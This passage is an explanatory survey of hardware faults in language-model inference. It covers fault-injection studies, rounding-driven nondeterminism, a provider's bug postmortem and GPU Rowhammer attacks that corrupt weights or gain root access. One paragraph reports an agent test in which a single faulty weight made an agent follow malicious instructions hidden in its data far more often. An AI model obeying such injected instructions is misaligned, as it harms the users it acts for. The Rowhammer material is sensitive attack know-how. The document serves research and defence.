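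The two studies' results differ for the layers in between. In Llama 3.2 3B, Chai and colleagues found the first layer most fragile, with an error rate near 30 per cent, and several early GPT-2 layers were also fragile. The methods differ too much to tell which result is right. Chai and colleagues counted any changed token as an error, while Huang and colleagues counted wrong final answers and tested only one choice of bit and location in this experiment.

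The KV cache was more robust than the weights. A bit flip in the cache lowered accuracy on ARC by between 0.23 points (DeepSeek) and 0.78 points (Phi), compared with 1.29 and 1.38 points for a flipped weight during prefill. Damage to a token that receives little attention has little effect. But some layers of the cache were much more sensitive than others. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50 per cent with faults in layer 8 and 73.33 per cent with faults in layer 9. Huang and colleagues suspect that certain layers gather most of the context, but they have not shown this.

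Mixture-of-experts models are also partly protected because a flipped weight has no effect if it belongs to an expert (a group of weights) that the model doesn't use. In tests on ARC and BoolQ, a Phi model of this type with 41.9 billion weights activated only 20 to 30 per cent of its experts. A flipped weight during prefill lowered its ARC score by 0.66 points, about half the drop in the ordinary Phi. Computation faults affected the two models similarly. The router, the small component that chooses the experts, is the weak spot because one error there can send a token to the wrong experts. It holds less than 0.1 per cent of the weights, so a random fault rarely hits it.

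This advantage may not hold for every model or task. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that a different mixture-of-experts model was less reliable than an ordinary model on multiple-choice tests but more reliable when writing text. Each study compared only one pair of models.

### The bit that does most of the damage

In float16, bit 14 is the top bit of the exponent. When Huang and colleagues flipped it during prefill, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.00 to 62.79 per cent. Guessing gets about half the answers right on a yes-or-no test, so little of the model's ability was left. Flips in other positions gave accuracies between 80.46 and 92.89 per cent. The top of that range is well above the fault-free score, which suggests the figures for individual bits are rather noisy.

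Even so, bit 14 seems to account for nearly all of the average loss. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits this bit one time in 16, and a sixteenth of the 21.21-point drop is 1.33 points, close to the 1.29-point loss measured for random computation faults in the same model, test and stage. This suggests that most flips do almost nothing and a few do severe damage.

This also helps explain why Huang and colleagues rank the number formats, from best recovery to worst, as quantised integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip can't multiply it by a huge factor. Float32 and bfloat16 have equally large exponent fields, but float32 has twice as many bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to land on the dangerous bit.

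Two flips in the same weight did more harm than one. Phi averaged about 65.5 per cent over the 13 tests without faults, 63.97 per cent with one flipped bit and 61.92 per cent with two, so the loss more than doubled, from about 1.6 to 3.6 points. Two random flips are also twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit.

Researchers often inject double flips because ECC repairs single ones. But ECC usually detects double flips and stops the job, so these experiments apply more directly to GPUs with ECC switched off.

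### How a wrong token steers the rest

After a fault changes a token, the model continues from the changed text, so the harm depends on which token changed. Huang and colleagues tested this by injecting faults at different points in Phi's answers to GSM8K and HumanEval. Errors in early steps were more likely to persist than errors in later ones. Early tokens often determine the model's approach to the problem, while later ones fill in the details.

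Faults at some tokens do much more harm than faults at neighbouring ones. For one GSM8K question, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step between steps 4 and 64. The final answer was still right almost every time at most of these steps, but accuracy fell by up to 10 points at two of them. The model was probably generating tokens on which the reasoning depended at those two steps, such as a number used in the calculation, whereas an error in a word like "the" usually does no harm.

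A model can also correct an error partway through its answer. Sun and colleagues found that models made fewer final errors on reasoning tasks when they wrote out intermediate steps, because they could recover from a corrupted token along the way. Beam search also helped against computation faults. It compares several possible continuations, so it can reject one with a corrupted token in favor of a better one.

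### Crashes and wrong addresses

Chai and colleagues tested six models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion weights. With one flipped bit per run, an average of 21.7 per cent of runs crashed or gave a changed answer. With eight flips, this rose to 85.6 per cent. Most single-flip failures were crashes. Software injection does not reproduce these crashes because it changes only the model's data.

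The crashes came mainly from integer instructions, which the GPU uses to work out where in memory its data is. A flipped bit often produces an address outside the program's memory, and the GPU stops with an error. Occasionally the wrong address is still valid, and the GPU writes a correct number to the wrong place and carries on. Of 200 silent errors the researchers traced through the machine code, 11 per cent came from such addresses and 89 per cent from wrong numerical values.

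In one of the numerical cases, the GPU was computing a reciprocal, and the flip changed the value in the register from about 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10^37. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number causes exactly this change, a factor of 2^128. Flips in this bit led to silent errors in 23.4 per cent of runs with GPT-2 models and 24.2 per cent with Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1 per cent for the low bits. The top exponent bit is therefore the dangerous one in both software and instruction-level injection.

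The most common instructions were among the safest. A wrong input to a matrix multiplication or an addition usually did not change the answer. Instructions for shifting bits and computing addresses were fragile but rare.

### What simulated defects look like

Software studies usually assume that a fault flips one random bit in one number. This reasonably describes a particle striking a memory cell, but the lasting defects that Tung and colleagues simulated looked quite different.

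The roughly 25,000 silent errors examined produced about 600 million wrong numbers, an average of 24,000 per error. Just over half (50.68 per cent) of the wrong numbers had become zero. Faults in the control circuits typically had this effect, because they often stopped a computation from happening and left the output memory with its initial zeros. On a real server, that memory might hold older numbers instead. Infinities and NaNs made up 1.01 per cent, and the remaining 48.31 per cent were ordinary numbers with flipped bits.

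Most of those ordinary numbers had several wrong bits, and no more than 40 per cent had a single flipped bit, whichever part of the chip had the fault. Earlier CPU research that Tung and colleagues cite had found single flips in 72 to 98 per cent of cases. The low fraction bits were wrong most often and the exponent bits least often, probably because the circuits that handle exponents are simpler.

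The wrong numbers also came at regular intervals. A GPU handles threads, its parallel strands of work, in groups of 32, and several threads can share one circuit, so a defect in that circuit can damage every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth result. Faults in the control circuits often damaged 20 to 75 per cent of the affected core's output, while faults in the arithmetic units usually damaged much less.

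| | Usual software injection | Simulated lasting defects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | One | Often thousands, at regular intervals |
| Wrong bits in each | One, all positions equally likely | Usually several, mostly low bits |
| Numbers that become zero | Rare | About half |
| Duration | One pass, or one answer for a weight | As long as the chip is in use |

The losses LLMFI reports may be higher or lower than those a defective chip would cause. A defect hits the dangerous exponent bits less often than random flips do, which should make each wrong number less harmful. But it produces many more wrong numbers, as the worst of the defective machines at Amazon did, and it may do so in every answer. LLMFI's results apply best to isolated errors on otherwise healthy hardware.

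### Faults during training

Other researchers have injected faults into training, where the damage can stay in the weights that every later answer uses. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 error patterns from simulated H100 circuits and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs of small GPT-2 models. Depending on the number format, between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs produced a model that predicted text about as well as one trained without faults. The others crashed, or finished normally with a worse model. Some models with a nearly normal loss still did worse on later language tests. Final quality varied less in bfloat16 than in float16, the opposite of LLMFI's ranking for inference, although bfloat16 runs crashed more often. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors with the most lasting effects can be the hardest to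 notice. Wrong queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end of training, while wrong values caused spikes that faded. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that the weights drifted from their correct values in every run of one experiment with faulty matrix multiplications, including runs with a normal loss. The paper describes its injection rates as a stress test. The main experiments in *TrainSDC* were also severe, with 100,000 wrong numbers at a time in models of about 130 million weights.

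### What average scores hide

A fault can turn a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one, and the two effects cancel out in an average accuracy score. In more than 13 million injections, Sun and colleagues measured an average relative loss of 2.28 per cent and a maximum of 13.09 per cent. Computation faults raised the scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. When the researchers looked at the generated text itself, they found a marked decline in quality that was not visible in the overall scores.

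Averages can also obscure rare, catastrophic failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a model with 125 million weights stored as 8-bit integers, in which each bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. Most of the damaged models still predicted text almost normally, but 26 of them (5.2 per cent) failed catastrophically. Each trial could involve many flips, so 5.2 per cent isn't the failure rate for a single flip. But when the researchers replayed flips from some of the failed trials one at a time, they found some that could wreck the model on their own. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can therefore do far more harm than random errors.

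Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion weights, and it is unclear how the results change with model size. In each of the three model families that Chai and colleagues tested, the larger model crashed or changed its answer less often overall, but on some tasks it lost accuracy faster.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, used newer models with 27 to 30 billion weights, still small compared with the leading commercial systems. They ran these models as agents, which carry out a task by calling software tools. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one random weight at the start and left them flipped until the run ended. On a test of smart-home commands, one model's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent, a loss similar to those in smaller models.

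Many of the failures were obvious. In 11.3 per cent of the faulty runs on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, the same model repeated a single token until it reached its limit, and it never recovered. In runs with badly formed tool calls, it still completed the task 24.4 per cent of the time, for example by detecting that nothing had changed and trying again. Across three tests, faults increased the amount of text the model generated by 38 per cent, and nearly all of the increase came from repetition.

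Other errors would be much harder to catch. Sometimes the agent wrote fluently and sent a valid command with the wrong content: it misread a number, changed a transaction without a good reason, or reported a problem to the wrong place. A check of the command's form would have passed all of these. Rubey and colleagues give examples of such errors but no rate, and say better statistics are needed to separate them from ordinary variation between runs.

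An average over many faults can hide a serious one. AgentDojo also measures how often an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Over all the random faults, this rate hardly changed, going from 32.7 to 32.5 per cent. Rubey and colleagues then repeated the whole test with a fault in one weight that had already made the agent follow such an instruction. The rate rose from 31 to 43 per cent, and from 57 to 92 per cent in tasks involving the messaging program Slack. This fault may be very unusual, since they picked it because it had caused a failure. But the damaged model completed 58 per cent of its normal tasks, against 56 per cent before, so an operator who watched only that figure would have had no reason to suspect the hardware.

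## Repeated runs on healthy hardware: why the same prompt gives different answers

A fault-injection experiment compares a disturbed run with an undisturbed one, so undisturbed runs need to give the same output. On a busy server, their outputs often differ. Some of this variation is intentional, because most chatbots draw each token at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the server uses greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. The answer can still change, even when every chip works perfectly, because of how computers round numbers.

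### Why the order of a sum matters

Float16 has 10 fraction bits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 should give 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. Under the usual rule, a tie rounds to the number whose last fraction bit is 0, which here is 2,048. Adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But if the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and adding that to 2,048 gives exactly 2,050.

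Floating-point addition is not associative. The chip rounds after each step, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Formats with fewer fraction bits round more coarsely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. In bfloat16, the result is about 1.008 when 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added first, and exactly 1 when 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

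*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how GPUs limit the problem by keeping the running totals of a matrix multiplication in 32 bits and rounding to 16 bits only when they store the result. The totals still depend slightly on the order of addition, and occasionally the difference is enough to move the stored number to the next 16-bit value.

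### How other requests change the order

A GPU has many processing cores and is fast only when most of them are busy, so a program may divide its work differently depending on how much there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. If there is only one row, one core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the program adds the two results. If there are four rows, each core gets whole rows and adds the numbers in each row from left to right.

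Suppose one row is 2,048, 1, 1, 1 in float16. Summing each half and then adding the results gives 2,048 + 2 = 2,050, while adding from left to right gives 2,048. The true sum is 2,051, so both results are inexact, but the hardware is working correctly in both cases.

On a language model server, every request adds rows to the batch, so the number of rows depends on how many other customers are using the server. GPU software uses the batch size to decide how to split up matrix multiplications, normalisation and attention. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that prefix caching changes how much of a prompt the GPU processes at once, and therefore how attention groups the tokens when adding up their contributions. When several GPUs share a model, the method for combining their partial results can also depend on how much data the batch contains.

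The programs that language models use for inference almost always fix the order of additions in advance for a given batch size. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would produce the same outputs, but a customer has no control over the other requests. Thread timing is a common alternative explanation. GPUs run thousands of threads in parallel, and the order would be unpredictable if each thread added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to thread scheduling in this way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, rejects that explanation. When a test program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

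Cankaya's tests support Thinking Machines Lab's account. With the same GPU model, software, number format, number of cooperating GPUs and batch size, repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different physical cards. The one exception was a program for unpacking weights stored as integers, in which threads added their results in whatever order they finished. The content of the other requests in the batch never made a difference, so this effect doesn't carry one customer's words into another's answer. Batch size did not always matter. Prefill results stopped depending on it for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and in the decode stage neighbouring sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same bits.

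### Eighty versions of one answer

A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model was choosing between "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent, but in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent, so the two answers diverged from that word on.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where they gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The answers kept diverging after that, and by the end there were 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

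To find out how often such splits change a result, Xin and colleagues gave two models the 1,319 arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test set. They ran the set with 8 requests at a time, with 64 and with all of them at once, and changed nothing else.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
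| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7 to 94.0% | 94.6 to 94.9% |

Most of the changes were therefore only in wording. Where the final answer changed, about as many answers became right as became wrong, so an operator comparing only the accuracy scores would have seen little difference. But a customer with one of those 33 problems could have got a right or wrong answer depending on when they asked.

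### Longer answers, other GPUs, lower precision

GSM8K solutions are short. Yuan and colleagues used harder problems, and two of the models they tested were reasoning models that write thousands of tokens before answering. They ran every test with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and MATH500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems).

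| Model | AIME, bfloat16 | MATH500, bfloat16 | AIME, float16 | MATH500, float16 | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

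The variation on AIME looks large partly because the test has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500 the same model's score varied by about one point, which is still enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models on a leaderboard.

Answer length varied far more. For the first model in the table, the standard deviation for a single AIME problem averaged about 9,200 tokens in bfloat16. For Qwen2.5, which doesn't write long reasoning, it was 211 tokens, though the researchers also capped its answers at 2,048 tokens and those of the reasoning models at 32,768. A long answer has more near-ties where rounding can change which token the model picks, and more text in which the effects can build up.

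Precision made the largest difference. In bfloat16, more than 90 per cent of the first model's MATH500 answers split at some point, against 2.2 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Full 32-bit inference roughly doubles the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each multiplication. This used 34 per cent less memory than full 32-bit storage, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers split. Averaging over repeated runs also helped. When they drew tokens at random, the same model's bfloat16 score on AIME varied across six set-ups by 1.7 points with 16 runs averaged and by 0.4 points with 64.

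Cankaya also found that number format and precision had the largest effect on the numbers inside a model. The attention program came next, followed by the GPU model, and batch size was among the smaller influences. This ranking is by size of numerical difference, and even a small difference can change the outcome of a near-tie, as the GSM8K results show.

Different GPU models give different results because their circuits group additions differently. An A100's matrix unit adds eight bfloat16 products to the running total in one step, and other generations use other groupings. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials with lookup tables that differ between designs. These differences are deterministic. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that imitates each rounding step, and it reproduced the results of several NVIDIA GPU models bit for bit.

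### Kernels that always add in the same order

Thinking Machines Lab removed the dependence on load by rewriting the model's kernels. A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For attention, the kernel fixes the size of each piece of work instead of the number of pieces. It always divides a KV cache of 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas a standard kernel might use four pieces of 250 at one load and two of 500 at another. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

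A fixed order slows the model down because it can't suit every batch. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version 55 and an improved one 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for SGLang. In tests of 50 trials each, the standard mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

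The slowdown can also affect customers who never asked for repeatable answers. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. When an eleventh request required deterministic output, the server had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

By late 2026 both of the main open-source serving programs offered such a mode, and both left it off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta that supports certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and lists the models on which the developers have checked it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also describes a seed, a starting number for the random draws, which can make answers repeatable at temperatures above zero. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers still changed in all 20 tests in which another request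 in the batch used a different method of picking tokens.

Xin and colleagues also timed both modes on four H100s. Depending on the load, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The worst cases came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Their system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the few values that let the batch affect which kernel runs. It took 1.01 to 1.22 times as long as the standard mode.

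*CoRun* instead processes each prompt alone, then pads every decode batch to the same size with dummy requests, so the standard kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. This gave 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes most of the computation when few customers are active. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built batch-invariant kernels into both training and inference for its V4 models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead. The overhead of repeatable inference has evidently fallen a good deal since 2025, at least for operators willing to replace parts of their software.

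Reinforcement learning gives developers a strong reason to make results match exactly. A serving program writes answers, and a separate training program recomputes the probability of each token before adjusting the model's weights. With standard software, Xin and colleagues found that only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent of these probabilities agreed to the last bit. They then repeated a bfloat16 training recipe already known to be unstable. The model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps with standard software, but reached 0.843 in a run where the two programs agreed exactly. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and found that a statistical correction for the mismatch could also prevent it, without exact agreement.

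All these methods have the same limit. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only if the hardware type, software, number format and number of cooperating GPUs stay the same. Customers of a commercial service usually can't check any of these. In 2025, Anthropic warned in its API reference that results would not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Rounding differences arise when correct programs run on sound chips. In August and early September 2025, however, many users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers because of three overlapping software bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains them in unusual detail. The company runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, each of which needs its own optimisations. It aims for equal quality on all three, which is a looser standard than identical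 text.

The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then increased the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

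On 25 August, engineers introduced a faulty setting on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some replies to English questions had Thai characters in the middle, and some of the code the model wrote had obvious syntax errors.

The last bug was in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. Claude computed token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits, and the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper problem. The TPUs used an approximate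 method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and the compiled version of that method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had enabled debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where it withdrew the change as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, which slightly reduced efficiency.

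None of this involved a defective chip. A compiler bug affects every chip that runs the same code under the same conditions and goes away when engineers restore the old code, whereas a hardware defect stays with one device whatever the software version. The symptoms can still be much alike. The TPU bug changed its behaviour under debugging tools, and the defective machines at Amazon made fewer errors when monitoring slowed them down. At ByteDance, failures caused by bad GPUs looked like software bugs.

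Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups of servers first. These checks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

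A standard benchmark could have missed a fault that ruined 0.8 per cent of all answers. Such a fault would lower the score by at most 0.8 points, well within the margin of error, which Xin and colleagues put at about 1.3 points either way for 1,319 problems and an accuracy near 94 per cent.

### When a different answer is informative

Getting a different answer to the same prompt on a standard server is not evidence of a fault. In the worst case of the earlier fleet example, where every defective chip failed on every request, hardware errors affected 0.8 per cent of answers. Changing the load on healthy servers changed the wording of 37 to 60 per cent of the GSM8K answers and the final result of 1.2 to 2.5 per cent. An operator who reran requests and investigated every mismatch would spend nearly all their time on healthy machines. Outsiders checking a provider's output have the same problem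 and have to allow for some rounding error.

That allowance can let real faults go unnoticed. A defective chip whose results are off by less than 0.001, like one of the ByteDance GPUs, may change an answer only when two possible next words are nearly tied, just as a busier server would. Nobody could tell from the text alone which had caused the change.

A mismatch between two runs is much more informative when inference is repeatable. If an operator fixes the order of every sum and runs a request on two cards of the same model with the same software, healthy hardware should give identical bits. Any difference then points to a fault or to a setting the operator failed to hold constant, so replaying requests can help find bad chips. *DeepSeek-V4* also recommends deterministic training for tracking down hardware and software problems. The comparison doesn't require a batch-invariant mode, since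 Cankaya got identical bits from unmodified vLLM. Without that mode, though, the operator has to record the batch size at every step and use the same sizes in the replay. The comparison also misses software bugs that affect both cards in the same way.

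## Attack demonstrations: flipping bits in GPU memory on purpose

The faults in the previous sections were accidents or researchers' imitations of accidents. Rowhammer lets an attacker cause faults deliberately. A program can flip bits in memory it has no permission to change by repeatedly reading its own data. Researchers have studied the effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of it on a separate graphics card. By August 2026 the same group at the University of Toronto had used it to take over a computer whose GPU had error-correcting code switched on.

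### Why reading one row can change another

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. To read anything in a row, the chip has to open the whole row and copy it into a buffer. The charge in the cells leaks away, so the chip also refreshes every row regularly, about every 23 milliseconds on NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation card.

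Opening a row disturbs nearby rows slightly and makes their cells leak charge faster. Normally the next refresh comes soon enough to restore the charge. But if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that the chip reads the opposite bit. The next refresh then preserves the wrong value. Charge represents a 1 in some cells and a 0 in others, so flips occur in both directions.

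Newer memory tends to be easier to disturb because its cells are smaller and closer together. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites earlier measurements in which the first flips took about 139,000 row openings in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the later DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. In the A6000's GDDR6 memory, Lin and colleagues needed at least 12,300 openings of a row on one side of the weak cell. Hu and colleagues needed about 8,500 when they used the rows on both sides.

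Memory makers have added a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and all the attacks described here got past it.

A weak cell usually flips again in the same direction under the same conditions. Attackers can therefore look for weak cells in their own memory and use them later, when those cells hold somebody else's data.

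### One flip that ruins an image model

Lin and colleagues tested four banks of an A6000's memory for 30 hours each, with ECC off, and found eight weak cells. They then attacked an image-recognition model that took turns with the attacker's program on the same card. The attacker could influence where the model's weights were stored in memory, and so get one of them onto a weak cell.

They attacked five models that stored their weights in float16. For each model and cell they made 50 attempts, placing a different weight on the weak cell each time, and reported the worst result. The table shows the percentage of images each model labelled correctly, for two of the cells.

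| Model | No flip | Flip in the top exponent bit | Flip in a fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

The test images come from 1,000 categories, so 0.1 per cent accuracy is no better than random guessing. One flipped bit had reduced the model's accuracy to that level, while a flip in the fraction had almost no effect.

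An attacker can hit the top exponent bit far more often than random flips do. The software always stores 16-bit weights in the same alignment, so a given memory cell holds the same bit position of whichever weight is stored there. An attacker who finds a cell that can be flipped and holds the top exponent bit can therefore hit that bit every time. The flip also has to go from 0 to 1, because most weights have a 0 in that position. Six of the eight cells flipped that way.

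Attackers can also keep trying until an attempt does damage. Averaged over the five models, the largest accuracy loss from any single attempt was 20 per cent after two attempts and more than 99 per cent after eight. Fault-injection experiments usually include the harmless attempts in their averages, which is one reason the results here look so much worse than those of Huang and colleagues for the same bit.

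The attack did little damage to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit in that format. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one that did.

### More flips on more cards

Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and found flips on 16 of them, which suggests that the eight flips found earlier on a single card were not peculiar to that card. The number ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte of tested memory. They found none on eight cards of the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada.

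They also had a more effective method, which produced 379 flips on the same four banks of one A6000, compared with 11 for the code from *GPUHammer*. Of these 379, 347 went from 0 to 1, the direction that makes a small weight huge. The test averaged about 95 flips per bank, though the paper's abstract gives an average of 129.

In *GeForge*, published at about the same time in spring 2026, Wan, Guo and colleagues found more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060. This is a common desktop card, so the problem is not confined to expensive workstations.

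*GPUThor* then produced far more bit flips, mainly by opening the rows next to the weak cells more often between refreshes. The researchers tested four banks on each of four cards with ECC off, and ran the *GPUHammer* method on the same cards for comparison.

| Card | Flips with the *GPUHammer* method | Flips with *GPUThor* | *GPUThor* flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |
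| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier work compares its A5000 with the A6000 in *GPUHammer*. On the same card, the increase was between 143-fold and 2,602-fold. That still brings the A5000 close to the worst results for ordinary DDR4 memory, about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

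On the A6000, about one bit in 75,000 was now weak, compared with one in 540 million in the original *GPUHammer* test. A language model that fills 16 gigabytes would occupy about 250 weak cells at the older rate and about 1.8 million at the newer rate. If weak cells were spread evenly over the bit positions, about 16 of the 250 would hold a top exponent bit, compared with more than 110,000 of the 1.8 million.

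### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

An attacker can do more with a bit flip than damage a weight directly. Programs on a GPU normally can't read each other's data, because each has its own page tables, which translate the addresses the program uses into physical locations in memory. The GPU keeps these tables in the same memory as everything else, so Rowhammer can corrupt them too. If a flip makes one of the attacker's own entries point to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

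After that, the attacker needs no further flips. This access lets them write any value into any weight, regardless of which memory cells are weak.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed what such an attacker could do on an A6000 with ECC off. A program that started with no special privileges read secret keys that an NVIDIA cryptography library was using and copied a language model's weights out of memory, so the flip led to a breach of confidentiality as well as integrity.

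It also altered cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that performs matrix multiplication. Changing a single branch, a point where the code chooses what to do next, reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 per cent to zero. The attack left the weights unchanged, so an operator who compared them with a clean copy would have found no difference.

A GPU can also read and write the main memory of the computer it sits in. A component called the IOMMU can restrict which parts the GPU reaches, but Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the default BIOS settings leave it off. With the IOMMU off, the attacks in *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* could read and change all of the computer's memory. The attack in *GPUBreach* worked even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver trusts. It gained a root shell, which gives full control of the machine.

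The next table compares the attacks, using the flip rates that *GPUThor* collects for the A6000.

| Attack | Flips per bank | Most serious result | Computer taken over with IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 2.0 | Image models reduced to guessing | Not attempted |
| *GeForge* | 2.2 | Root access | No |
| *GPUBreach* | 5.6 | Root access | Yes |
| *GDDRHammer* | 94.8 | Access to all of the computer's memory | No |
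| *GPUThor* | 14,311 | Root access with ECC on | Yes, but only with a rare silent error |

The number of flips is a poor guide to how serious an attack is. *GPUBreach* achieved far more than *GDDRHammer* in one respect with far fewer flips, because one flip in the right place is enough. More flips mainly save time. With ECC off, the *GPUHammer* method took almost 22 hours to find a usable flip on an A6000 and take control of the GPU's memory, while *GPUThor* took 1.1 minutes.

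### Error correction as a defence

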